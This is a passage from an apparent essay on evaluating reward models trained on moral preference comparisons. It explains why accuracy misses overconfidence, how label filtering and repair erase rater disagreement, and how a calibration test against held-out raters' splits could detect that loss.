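Accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model is overconfident. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 on some test pairs, and each test label comes from one of them at random. A reward model that gives the majority's preferred reply a 70% chance and one that gives it a 99% chance will both be right on 70% of these pairs, which is the highest accuracy any model could expect. But their log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the recorded label), is 0.61 for the first model and 1.39 for the second. The second model's loss is also worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every reply a 50% chance.

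Benchmark designers also tend to remove contested pairs. RewardBench uses pairs in which one reply is known to be better. One of Wang and colleagues' three validation sets contains only pairs on which GPT-4 and the human rater agreed. Xu, Ye and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by half a point or less, which cut the test set from about 2,000 pairs to 1,400. Filtering makes sense when testing whether a model gets clear cases right, because a disputed label is a poor standard. But a repair that destroyed all information about moral conflict could leave scores on a filtered test unchanged or even raise them.

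### A test for lost ambivalence

A better test would compare a model's confidence with the opinions of people whose labels were not used to train it. The developer would collect moral comparisons from many raters, with several replies to each prompt and every pair of replies compared, so that cycles are possible. She would then make three training sets from the same pairs and train the same reward model on each. The table shows what each set contains for a pair on which ten raters split 7 to 3.

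| Training set | What it records | Probability the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | One label, from one of the ten raters at random | About 70%, if it can pool similar pairs |
| Repaired | The majority's choice, or the label left after cycle removal or flipping | Near 100% |
| Distribution-valued | The share 0.7 | 70% |

For a pair whose ten labels split 7 to 3, the distribution-valued set would use the loss −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.7. Training on the ten labels separately would give exactly ten times this loss, so a raw set that kept them all would be the same experiment. The raw set needs a single label per pair, as in most existing training data, to show what information is lost when labels are collected that way.

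New raters would then judge moral pairs that no model had trained on. With 100 raters per pair, the standard error of an even split is 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 70–30 split from near-unanimous agreement. The developer would calculate the log loss of each model's probabilities against the raters' splits.

The result would bear on the dispute about contradictions. If the labels that the repair changed were mostly mistakes, new raters should agree with the repaired model nearly every time. If those labels recorded real disagreement, new raters would split again, and the repaired model would be far more confident than they are. To tell disagreement between raters from ambivalence within one rater, the developer would repeat some questions to the same raters without telling them, and offer "equal" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

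The test pairs should include clear cases as well as contested ones, because a model that is unsure of everything would look good on contested pairs alone. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels at random cut the reward model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086, but only by making the model less sure of everything. A useful model should be confident about the recipe for a poison and unsure about the friend's tax fraud. The developer should also report the results after multiplying all of a model's score gaps by one constant. This can correct general overconfidence, but it can't restore lost information about which pairs are contested.

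The last stage would be to train an AI system with each reward model and examine its answers to contested prompts. This should be repeated at several values of β, because a low β can hide a split that the reward model has learned.

No published study appears to have run this test on moral comparisons, although parts of it exist. *Diverging Preferences* examined reward models on contested pairs, but not the effect of repairing moral labels. Afsharrad and colleagues included a method that trains on probabilities, but they used fixed values, such as 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.65 for a negligible one, instead of shares of raters, and they judged the method mainly by accuracy. *Scruples* could supply the data for a small first version for acts, since each of its pairs has votes from five annotators. Five votes give only a rough estimate of a split, though. If a population is evenly divided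 on a pair, all five annotators will still agree about 6% of the time.
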